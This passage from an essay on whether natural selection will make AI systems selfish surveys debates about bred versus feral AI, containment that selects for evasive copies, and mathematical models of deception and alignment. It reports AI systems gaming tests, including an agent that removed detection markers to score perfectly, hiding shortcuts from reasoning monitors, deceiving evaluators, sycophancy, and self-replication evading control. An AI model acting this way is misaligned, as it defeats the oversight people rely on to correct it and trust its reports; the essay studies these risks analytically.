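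Selection also removed some of the variation. In eight of the ten runs of the second market, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the ten runs without selection. But rewriting kept producing new instructions, so the population could keep changing. A population built on a few model lineages can therefore evolve a good deal, though only within the range of behaviour that instructions can bring out of a model. For example, if a model reliably refuses to help with fraud, telling it not to get caught will make little difference.

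The argument holds only if harmful traits also persist from one model to the next. Hendrycks points out that even developers who train a new model from scratch reuse earlier designs, data and training methods. But a developer who notices a harmful trait can try to remove it from the next version, so the harmful traits most likely to persist are those that nobody notices or that the developer finds profitable.

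### Two meanings of "selfish"

A product can be selfish in the evolutionary sense and still benefit people, as the faster and safer web browser did. Hendrycks also says that an AI system often behaves selfishly when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless, even if it has no concept of humans. He calls AI systems selfish, too, if they are altruistic towards one another but not towards people. He explains that even a worker bee that dies defending its hive is selfish if we treat the information that gets copied as the beneficiary, because the bee's relatives carry the same information.

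If selfishness is defined this broadly, selection favours it almost trivially, because selection favours whatever propagates itself best. But it no longer follows that the favoured systems will harm people, unless the traits that help AI systems spread also tend to be harmful. Whether they do depends on who chooses the systems and what those people can observe. Boudry and Friederich, for example, reply in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that selection directed by people may favour docile systems.

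*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI systems for being useful, which tends to make them submissive and flattering rather than domineering. Flattery is still dangerous, according to the paper, because a chatbot that agrees with everything can reinforce a user's delusions. The paper cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people who then became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves.

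Pleasing users is different from benefiting them. For example, a user who enjoys being flattered may return to an AI system, helping it spread, even if the user is worse off. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) formally derives the related result that selection favours deception as well as capability if deceiving human evaluators adds to fitness.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* finds nothing in present selection pressures that would give AI systems a desire for control. But a company that wants more sales may prefer an agent that is good at acquiring money, data and influence, so an agent can be both useful to its owner and power-seeking. Satisfying the owner also does not protect other people. When dirty cars passed emissions tests in New York, the drivers were satisfied, but other people were still exposed to the pollution.

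Selection can favour AI systems that are really concerned for people, because this concern helps them to spread if users prefer it. An indifferent system that imitates concern will do just as well in everything users can observe, but it will do better only if it can gain by harming them unnoticed. The strength of Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on how often such opportunities arise and how well AI systems can recognise them.

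One can also think that evolving AI systems are dangerous without thinking that selfishness is the reason. *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, by Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, appeared in the journal *Philosophy of Science* in 2026. Pilgrim and colleagues list it alongside Hendrycks's paper among warnings that AI systems may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways.

The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how a bad result can arise without self-interest. In the market that charged for text, the surviving agents were cheap to run and usually wrong. Pilgrim and colleagues compare this to the selfish behaviour that Hendrycks describes, but no agent was pursuing its own interests, since none knew the payment rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds.

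### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks proposes several ways to counteract selection for selfish systems, and admits that each has weaknesses:

| Remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Train systems with better objectives | They may exploit loopholes, or behave well only during tests |
| Have a system simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories negotiate and vote | This makes extreme decisions less likely but does not guarantee good ones |
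| Check whether a system honestly reports its beliefs | It may sincerely believe that a harmful plan is safe |
| Add an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions | It has to be robust enough that the system cannot disable it |
| Inspect a system's internal workings | They may be too complex to understand |
| Help AI systems band together against any that seek power | They could collude against people, or one could be stronger than all the rest |
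| Regulate AI and make international agreements | Rules achieve little if nobody enforces them |

Hendrycks illustrates the problem of loopholes with an AI system that researchers trained to score points in a boat-racing game. It went in circles hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats and caught fire, but scored more than systems that followed the course. Training against deception has another weakness, which is that a capable AI system might behave well only during tests. Human societies have punished aggression and cheating for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because people inclined to cheat behave well when they expect to be caught.

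He recommends using many safeguards together, so that one catches what another misses. If each of three safeguards misses 10% of dangerous systems and their failures are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. But if the same kind of deception defeats all of them, 10% still get through. Combining safeguards is therefore much more valuable if they work in different ways, for example if one tests a system's behaviour and another examines its internal workings.

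Hendrycks also advises against giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which systems spread. He would avoid building systems that can suffer or that would deserve rights for other reasons.

Hendrycks's most ambitious proposal is for companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to remove the competitive pressure. He cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that countries can agree to limit dangerous technologies. His model for domestic regulation is American commercial aviation, where regulators approve new aircraft before they enter service and deaths fell by 95% over 20 years. Aviation regulators learned many of their lessons from crashes, but he argues that governments should regulate AI before equivalent accidents happen.

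## Whether AI systems are bred or evolve on their own

Hendrycks proposed his remedies because he expects selection to favour selfish AI systems by default. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that it will. In *The Selfish Machine*, they accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, and that AI systems could become selfish and dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human supervision. But they think today's systems are more like farm animals than wild ones, because people decide which ones reproduce.

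### Darwinian spaces

Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 that some populations that evolve by selection are more Darwinian than others. He placed them in an imaginary space with a dimension for each feature that matters, such as how closely offspring resemble their parents, or how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck. A population of finches would be close to the paradigm case. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because they copy themselves but produce no new variants.

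Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems develop very differently from finches. A finch inherits its genes from two parents, whereas a developer can borrow methods from any number of rivals, so AI lineages mix. Developers can also replace a whole design at once, while finches change in small steps. Most importantly, people guide the process. Engineers can predict some of the effects of a change before they make it, and companies choose which versions to keep. Even if every variant arose by chance, their choices would still influence which traits spread.

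Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AI systems will evolve, he uses Lewontin's broad definition, which includes deliberate breeding. But his reasons for expecting them to be selfish come from wild animals, which nobody breeds. Many breeds of dog are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. That process also fits Lewontin's definition, so we can't tell from the definition alone whether selection will make AI systems selfish or obedient.

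### Domestication and going feral

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Animals that escape and breed without human control have gone feral.

Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems are still domesticated in this sense. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing and making altered copies of itself. An AI system would go feral if it began copying itself without supervision, and feral systems could evolve if their copies varied. Even then, selection might not be blind, because intelligent systems could plan their own successors. Such planning is not very reassuring, since people would still have lost control over which systems reproduce.

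A domesticated system can also be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI systems that are best at killing. Boudry and Friederich therefore claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

They expect most breeders to want docile systems, since customers prefer products that do as they are told and regulators can punish companies whose products do not. They point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to expensive settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite predictions that competition would erode its standards.

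Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulation contributed to both improvements, and that AI is harder to regulate because it has more uses and its workings are more obscure. Plane crashes also endanger the airlines' own customers, whereas many uses of AI mainly endanger other people. Lenient emissions tests in New York harmed people other than the garages' customers, and competition made the garages more lenient. Market demand is therefore a good reason to expect AI systems to obey their users, but a weaker reason to expect them to be safe for everyone else.

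### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

*Evolvable AI*, a paper published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, took a more pessimistic view. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with the AI researcher Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, a biologist known for his work on major transitions. The paper distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In breeder scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

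They argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among programs as simple as those in Tierra, a simulated world of self-copying code. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, illustrates that such behaviour doesn't require great intelligence with the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects. *Robot Evolution* had made a similar point in 2021, that physical robots could do serious harm with only an animal's intelligence.

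Both sides therefore agree that feral AI would be dangerous. They disagree about how close it is, and about how safe breeding is in the meantime. Boudry replied in a letter to the journal, and at greater length in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* The three researchers answered him in July in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), and he responded in another essay, *What Does AI Want?*

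### Selection for ability

Farmers have selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape human control. Müller and colleagues argue that AI is different because developers select for cognitive ability, and the capacity to evade control could increase with it as a correlated trait.

Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades and now easily beat the best human players, but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess programs show that a system can become very good at a task without acquiring such a desire. But they can only choose moves, so they are weak evidence about agents that can write software and use bank accounts.

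Animal breeding has also produced harmful traits that breeders did not intend. In the commercial line of hens described earlier, selection for egg production made the birds deadlier to one another, even though the breeders controlled the hens' reproduction throughout.

### Many selectors

Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and modify them. Users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this looks more like ecology than farming. Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may later select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

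Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people shaped medieval crops and dog breeds without any central plan. Dogs evolved in many directions because their breeders wanted different things, and he expects AI systems to diversify in the same way instead of all becoming selfish. He agrees that systems bred for engagement or attack could do harm, but blames the people who want those traits, as with cigarettes designed to be addictive.

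But individuals can act with foresight without anyone controlling the overall result. Ticket sites each chose when to show their fees, and together they created an industry standard that nobody had chosen. Darwin recognised a similar process in farming, where people who favour certain animals can gradually change a breed without intending to. He called this unconscious selection. Boudry's point about variety also depends on selectors having different tastes. If nearly all users enjoy flattery, thousands of independent choices will push AI systems towards it.

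### Tests that see only behaviour

In their July answer, Müller and colleagues say that tests of increasingly complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that testers will judge a system by what it does because they cannot fully understand its inner workings. Such tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in every 100,000 tasks. A trial of 10,000 tasks then has a 90% chance of finding no failures. If the system later handles 10 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

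Boudry accepts that this is a risk, but notes that breeders have nearly always worked this way. For thousands of years they selected dogs by appearance and behaviour while knowing nothing about genes. This was often successful, but accidents happened. In their original paper, Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

A poisonous potato variety harms the people who eat it, and farmers can stop planting it. A popular AI model may be doing the same task for millions of people when its fault appears, so its developers have more reason than potato breeders to worry about failures too rare to show up in tests.

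### Containment that selects for escape

Antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect imperfect attempts to control evolving AI to have the same effect, because the systems best at avoiding the controls will leave the most copies.

Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI system are running on the internet, and one in 10,000 has a heritable trait that makes it hard to find. A clean-up removes 99.9% of ordinary copies but only 10% of the evasive ones. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 90 evasive ones survive, so the evasive share rises from 0.01% to 8%. If the survivors multiply back to a million at equal rates and defenders repeat the clean-up, the evasive share rises to 99%.

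If the population had started with only 100 copies, the first clean-up would have had about a 90% chance of removing them all. Defenders therefore do best if they act before the population is large enough to contain many evasive variants.

Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, and thinks somebody will probably release it eventually, by accident or on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He also argues that defenders would have obedient AI systems to help them, and that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

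The comparison with parasites is reassuring only while feral AI needs people, since a parasite that kills all its hosts dies too. A competitor can benefit from its rival's extinction, and Boudry himself notes that early humans wiped out several species of large animal. Feral AI would at first depend on people to run its data centres and power stations, so the comparison with parasites might hold for some time.

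### What current systems show

Boudry disputes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's use of the Darwin Gödel Machine to argue that AI research is moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. This program picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write an altered version, and tests the result. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. By the definitions both sides use, this is breeding, although people no longer design each variant.

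Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, but accept that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying counts as evolution only if the copies also differ in heritable ways that affect how far they spread, but it does remove one obstacle to an ecosystem scenario.

The two sides disagree most about deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote in April that existing models can deceive, which makes it harder for people to tell which systems are safe. Boudry responded that language models learn from human writing and continue whatever story they are given, so a model given a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say. For deception to evolve by Darwinian selection, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations. He thinks honest systems win out instead, because developers retrain models that deceive.

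The July answer was that the origin of deception does not matter, because a system that can deceive people and act in the world has leverage over them. That leverage could help it gain new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variation. Boudry countered that real deception benefits the deceiver, whereas a language model in use has no stake in the outcome, because its future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

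*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* supports Boudry's claim that AI systems have no stake of their own. Living things must keep themselves alive, and evolution has given them drives that help, whereas language models take their goals from users' prompts. But a false statement can persuade an engineer to grant a system more access whether or not the system benefits. Boudry's claim about propagation is also too strong, because developers use people's reactions to one version of a model to train the next. If users or testers reward answers that mislead them, those answers affect later versions.

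### Precaution

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They add that policy should address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion, since some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society.

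Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. For example, Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But he notes that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for irreversible catastrophes.

The strength of this objection depends on how many benefits a precaution would rule out. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, which would rule out few. Banning all evolutionary methods in AI research would rule out more, since these methods can solve some problems that engineers cannot solve by design.

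The remaining dispute is over the April paper's question of whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the Covid virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI systems have always been domesticated. Müller and his co-authors said he had misread them. They meant that the routes by which such diseases arise were known before the pandemic, and that stricter rules could have constrained those routes. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route in advance, and thinks it will be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble.

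### What breeders actually select

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

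The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main training signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the usual evaluations and small user trials did not reveal the problem. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because its other results were good.

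Training adjusted a single model, so it did not select among AI systems. OpenAI did, acting as a breeder, when it replaced the old version with the new one. The case supports Boudry in one respect, since OpenAI kept control of reproduction and could withdraw the update within days. But it also shows that a breeder can choose a version for its good test results and get a harmful trait along with them.

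GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to act quickly. A slight increase would have been harder to notice, and several slight increases in successive versions could add up to a large one. Boudry and Friederich saw no compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up gradually without developers correcting it. The GPT-4o case isn't such a reason, because flattery isn't selfishness in their sense, but it suggests that a developer can miss a trait it has no test for.

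Models sometimes take shortcuts, finding ways to score well without doing a task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

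This too was training within one model, so it is only an analogy for selection in a population. But a developer choosing among many models could make the same mistake. Suppose that out of 100 models, 20 take no shortcuts, 70 take them and admit it, and 10 take them silently. If the developer discards every model that admits to shortcuts, 30 are left. The proportion that take shortcuts falls from 80% to 33%, which is an improvement, but the proportion that take them silently rises from 10% to 33%.

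Boudry and Friederich object that explanations based on deception are close to circular, because a system would have to be selfish already to want to deceive the people selecting it. In the example of the 100 models, silence spreads without any model wanting to survive, because the developer cannot see the shortcuts that the silent models take.

### People and AI as one evolutionary individual

Most of this debate treats people and AI systems as separate. The biologist Paul Rainey has proposed that they could become parts of a single evolutionary individual, in a major transition like the one in which two microbes merged to form the first complex cell. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that selection could then act on the combination as a whole.

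For this to happen, the combinations would have to vary, reproduce and resemble their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside conditions can impose these properties on groups that lack them, a process he calls ecological scaffolding. He illustrates it with an experiment on 60 bacterial communities that each began as an equal mix of red and green strains. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded half the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds, but when they kept the communities closest to an equal mix, both strains persisted.

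Rainey imagines a law that imposes reproduction on people and their AI devices in a similar way. Everyone would have to carry a device, and parents would have to copy what their devices had learned onto their children's. Families with more helpful devices might have more surviving children, who would inherit both the genes and the software. Some of this happens already when parents hand down phones with their apps and accounts. Unlike an inherited hammer, an AI device learns from its owner and responds to what the owner does. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups could alter what children's devices inherit.

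Rainey calls such a transition "imminently realizable", but selection on families would be slow. If a human generation takes 30 years, there are about three rounds of selection in a century. Meanwhile, developers would update the software many times, and most changes would come from the company rather than the parents. People also switch products, which breaks the link between parent and child.

Businesses could change faster. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey accepts that firms vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. AI could change this if software contained all of a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions. The firm could then copy the software to a new site and recruit people to work with it. The offshoot would closely resemble its parent, which would weaken Reydon and Scholz's objection that firms do not breed true.

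Market competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successful offshoots. Rainey expects these firms to hire and keep people who comply with the AI system's routines. This could happen even if no AI system were selfish towards people, as long as compliant workers made the firm easier to copy. But employees, unlike cells in a body, can resign, so they would keep some bargaining power unless most employers worked the same way.

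Joining a larger individual does not protect the interests of those that join. In the merger that produced complex cells, one partner gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy but has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that an evolutionary individual made of people and AI would need further organisation to also be a cognitive individual.

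### Controls on reproduction

Müller and colleagues propose restricting replication, treating variants of AI models as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. They want centralised human control over AI reproduction, and according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this control "needs to be absolute and complete".

Complete control is no longer possible for models whose weights the public has already downloaded. A government could still regulate the companies that rent out computing power, since a copy cannot spread without computers to run on. Central control also gives a great deal of power to whoever exercises it, so a narrower rule against agents that reproduce without permission may be easier to justify.

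A rule like that has to specify which systems it covers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest adding an assessment of evolvability to existing checks on AI. It would examine the whole system around a model, including its memory and tools, for five properties:

| Property | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| Replication | The system can start new copies of itself |
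| Heredity | Instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions |
| Variation | The system can rewrite itself, or people can retrain it or merge it with others |
| Selection | Rewards, test scores, sales or success at evading controls affect which versions last |
| Access | The system can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures |

Suppose a shop chain's AI assistants rewrite their own instructions, remember past customers and order stock online. Each month, head office copies the assistant with the highest sales to every branch. These assistants have heredity, variation, selection and access, but only head office can replicate them, so this is a breeder scenario. If the chain allowed an assistant to rent a computer and start a copy by itself, it would also have the last property, self-replication. An assessment of the underlying model alone would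 miss this change, because the model would not have changed.

Rana and Singh would allow agents to be released only under certain conditions. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would run in a restricted environment and carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Separate software would record each variant's riskier actions, and developers would have to test whether the variant still complies with shutdown commands in unfamiliar conditions.

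These are mostly yes-or-no requirements, although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds. One possible measure, borrowed from epidemiology, is the average number of new copies that each unauthorised copy makes before somebody removes it. After ten rounds of copying, a population of 1,000 would shrink to about 107 if the average were 0.8 and grow to about 6,200 if it were 1.2. Regulators would want to keep the average well below 1, because evasive variants would tend to raise it.

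Controls on copying may not be enough. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce. If that also applies to AI, agents that keep running and learning for years could evolve without making any copies, and a regulator would have to monitor how they change as well as how they spread.

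Rana and Singh also want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records of where each version's instructions, memories, tools and training signals came from. If a harmful trait appeared in one version, its developer could trace the likely source and find other versions that might have inherited it.

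## What mathematical models of evolving AI populations show

Much of the dispute over whether selection will make AI systems selfish has relied on comparisons with dogs, potatoes and bacteria. The economist Tyler Cowen complained when Hendrycks's paper appeared in 2023 that it reached extreme conclusions without a model, although biology and economics have plenty to borrow from. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he asked for a model with two features.

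Cowen argued that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, so systems should evolve to please people, at least at first. He doubted that most of us want ruthless assistants, any more than we want ruthless employees. He also pointed to what economists call a principal-agent contract, in which one party sets another's reward so that the second benefits from doing what the first wants. If an AI system shirked completely, people might stop investing in it, and it would leave fewer successors.

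Three papers from 2026 go some way towards answering him. Unlike the race models, which follow developers, they follow populations of AI systems.

### Successors by design

In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher published a theorem about average fitness, which says that selection alone can never lower it. The theorem follows from the Price equation if the trait in question is fitness itself and offspring match their parents:

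change in average fitness = variance in fitness / average fitness

A variance is never negative, so the change can't be negative either. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average should rise by 0.5. The more fertile kind makes up three quarters of the next generation, which raises the average to 2.5, as predicted.

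Mutation removes the guarantee, since most mutations are harmful. In living things, mutations are usually small and random, so biologists can calculate where selection and mutation balance. Harris argues in the April paper that this approach fails for AI systems that design their own successors, because a successor may have little in common with its parent.

Harris therefore replaces mutation with a branching tree. Each program has branches leading to the successors it might design, with a probability for each branch, and no program appears twice. People control fitness, which in this model is the computing power they give to a program's descendants, but they do not control the probabilities.

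That control does not guarantee progress. If every program designs a successor worse than itself, average fitness falls towards zero, because people have nothing better to choose from.

A program's own fitness is also a poor guide to how its descendants will do. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's line leads 3 to 2 after one generation but trails 3 to 4 after two. After ten generations, B's line is more than 300 times as large. Long-run growth rates, which Harris calls lineage exponents, determine which lines survive.

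Harris recovers something like Fisher's theorem by adding the assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy, which only ever copies itself. The population then cannot lose a good design, and average fitness approaches the highest reachable level. If fitness has no upper limit, the average can become enormous while a large share of each generation still fails completely.

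A developer could approximate locking by archiving every version and continuing to run the good ones. But the model holds each program's fitness fixed, so the result may not hold if people's needs change or attackers learn an old version's weaknesses.

High fitness is good for people only if they reward the right things. Harris considers a case in which a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real capability and what it gains from deceiving the people who judge it, and the two evolve independently. With locking and an upper limit, both approach their maximum. For example, if capability adds 10 to fitness and deception adds 2, deceptive programs will outnumber equally capable honest ones by about six to one after ten generations, starting from equal numbers.

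This result depends on deception making programs fitter. If people caught deceptive programs often enough and cut off their computing power, honesty would be the fittest strategy, as Boudry expects. Harris suggests judging programs by automatic tests instead of human opinion. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but programs could still exploit loopholes in the tests.

The model also leaves out communication between AI systems and any merging of their designs. This is a large omission because developers borrow freely from one another.

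### Alignment as a hedge

Lo and Zhao's model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) is closer to Cowen's idea of rewards that depend on conduct. They ask when selection would favour AI systems that give up some of their own growth to help people. They call this behaviour aligned, whatever the system's internal goals. In the evolutionary sense, it is altruistic towards people unless people give enough in return.

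Copies of one model share weights, data centres and power supplies, so a single failure can hit them all. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains why this makes it useful for copies to differ. In its model, circumstances reward finishing a task in 80% of generations and obeying a rule in the other 20%, and copies that do the wrong thing leave no successors. Any single copy does best by always finishing the task, but if they all do so, the whole lineage disappears the first time circumstances reward obeying the rule. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% obey the rule.

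Helping people can work in the same way, as a hedge against shared failures. In one of Lo and Zhao's numerical cases, each generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and a failure occurs in 5% of generations. In an ordinary generation, a helpful copy leaves 10% fewer successors than an unhelpful one (1.8 rather than 2). After a failure, people restore all the helpful copies and none of the others.

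A lineage with no helpful copies doubles in each ordinary generation and dies out at the first failure. If all its copies are helpful, it grows by a factor of 1.8 in ordinary generations and keeps its size in a failure. If half are helpful, it grows by a factor of 1.9 and loses half its copies in a failure. Over 100 generations with five failures, the mixed lineage ends up

(1.9 / 1.8)⁹⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 5.3

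times as large as the fully helpful one. No other mixture does better in the long run.

### When people help the wrong systems

The hedge works only if people restore the systems that helped them. Let

- *p* be the chance of a failure in each generation;
- *c* be the cost of helping, as a share of a copy's growth;
- *s* be the chance that people restore a helpful copy, and 1 − *s* the chance that they restore an unhelpful one;
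- *a* be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can do for it.

If *s* is above one half, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1)

or the nearest possible share if this is below 0% or above 100%. With a 5% chance of failure and a 10% cost, it gives these results:

| Accuracy of people's help (*s*) | Lineage cannot restore itself | Lineage has a quarter of people's ability |
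|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 26% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

When people often restore unhelpful copies, those copies are protected without having to help. If people distinguish helpful from unhelpful copies with only 50% accuracy, both have the same chance of being restored, so helping is only a disadvantage. Gratitude towards AI systems in general doesn't solve this problem. If helpful systems make people richer and people then build more data centres for all AI systems, rival lineages gain just as much.

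The table assumes that people help AI systems only after failures. If they also reward systems in ordinary times, selection favours full alignment whenever

(2*s* − 1)*B* ≥ *c*

where *B* is the size of the reward. With an accuracy of 80% and a reward worth 20% of a copy's growth, the left side is 12%, which more than covers a cost of 10%. Lo and Zhao compare this to Hamilton's rule, with 2*s* − 1 in the place of relatedness. It is also the part of their model closest to Cowen's contracts. Customers already pay for systems that help them, so the hedge matters most for help that nobody pays for, such as avoiding harm to strangers.

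The mixed lineage is possible only because copies act independently. If all the copies in a lineage acted alike in each generation, selection would favour either full alignment or no alignment. For a lineage that cannot restore itself, it would favour full alignment at an accuracy of 90% and no alignment at 80%.

Both conditions for the hedge could weaken over time. AI systems could become better at restoring themselves, or so numerous that each gets too little human help to matter. People could also stop checking which systems deserve help, since checking takes effort and others share the benefits. In the model, if everyone benefits equally from checking, selection eliminates the people who do it. But Lo and Zhao treat checking as a heritable habit that slows human population growth. Real societies can pay inspectors out of taxes, so the result is more useful as a warning about free riding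 than as a forecast.

A bargaining model also suggests that AI systems' dependence on people protects people only temporarily. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, finds that once AI systems neither need people nor have much to fear from them, people stay as well off as they were before AI only if the systems care about them. If variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, that care lasts only while people or institutions reliably penalise uncaring variants. Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable.

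Harsh penalties can backfire when inspectors make mistakes. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces growth by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, and inspectors misjudge 10% of the copies that don't fake. A 30% penalty favours real helpfulness, but a 90% penalty favours faking because honest copies lose too much to mistaken penalties. The example assumes that faking always fools the inspectors, so better inspection would allow stronger penalties.

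### Why faster adaptation can make a faulty objective worse

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways a population can respond to a change in its surroundings. In their numerical example, the best behaviour is to take a certain action 40% of the time, until a sudden change makes 60% best. At that point, only one individual in 10,000 already takes the action 60% of the time.

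- In Darwinian evolution, nobody's behaviour changes, so the rare individuals with the right behaviour have to outbreed the rest.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn. Each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap and passes on the improvement.
- In agent-directed evolution, AI systems also create variants of themselves, and an evaluator keeps the best one before learning begins. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half.

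Lo and Zhao measured how long each population took to recover 99% of the growth it was losing through outdated behaviour. The averages were 145 generations for Darwinian evolution, 22 for Lamarckian evolution and 6.2 for agent-directed evolution with one variant per generation.

The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the gap has to shrink to about a tenth of its original size. Learning alone leaves 90% of the gap after each generation, so this takes about 22 generations (0.9²² ≈ 0.1). A single variant closes a quarter of the gap on average, and learning then closes a tenth of the rest, leaving 67.5% after one generation and about 9% after six. Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because well-adapted individuals start out so rare that they need about 114 generations just to become common.

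Learning can be slower than selection. When each generation closed only 1% of the gap, the Lamarckian population needed 223 generations, more than the Darwinian one, because slow learners improve just enough to avoid being replaced quickly.

Now suppose the evaluator is mistaken, and its test gives the highest score for taking the action 50% of the time when 60% is best. The AI systems then approach 50% just as fast as they would have approached 60%, and creating more variants gets them there sooner. Their test scores keep improving, but their behaviour ends up 10 percentage points away from the best. A faster search cannot correct this error, because it still selects variants by their test scores.

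Selection can eventually correct the error in this model because real success determines which individuals reproduce, and a few already behave correctly. With the same starting numbers, those few would need roughly 450 generations to make up half the population. If the test rewarded 55%, which is closer to the truth, they would need about four times as long because their advantage would be smaller. This correction would not happen if a developer kept or discarded models purely by test score.

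Lo and Zhao cite a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program that rewrites coding agents. One of its agents was supposed to stop inventing results from tools it had not used. It got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect invented results.

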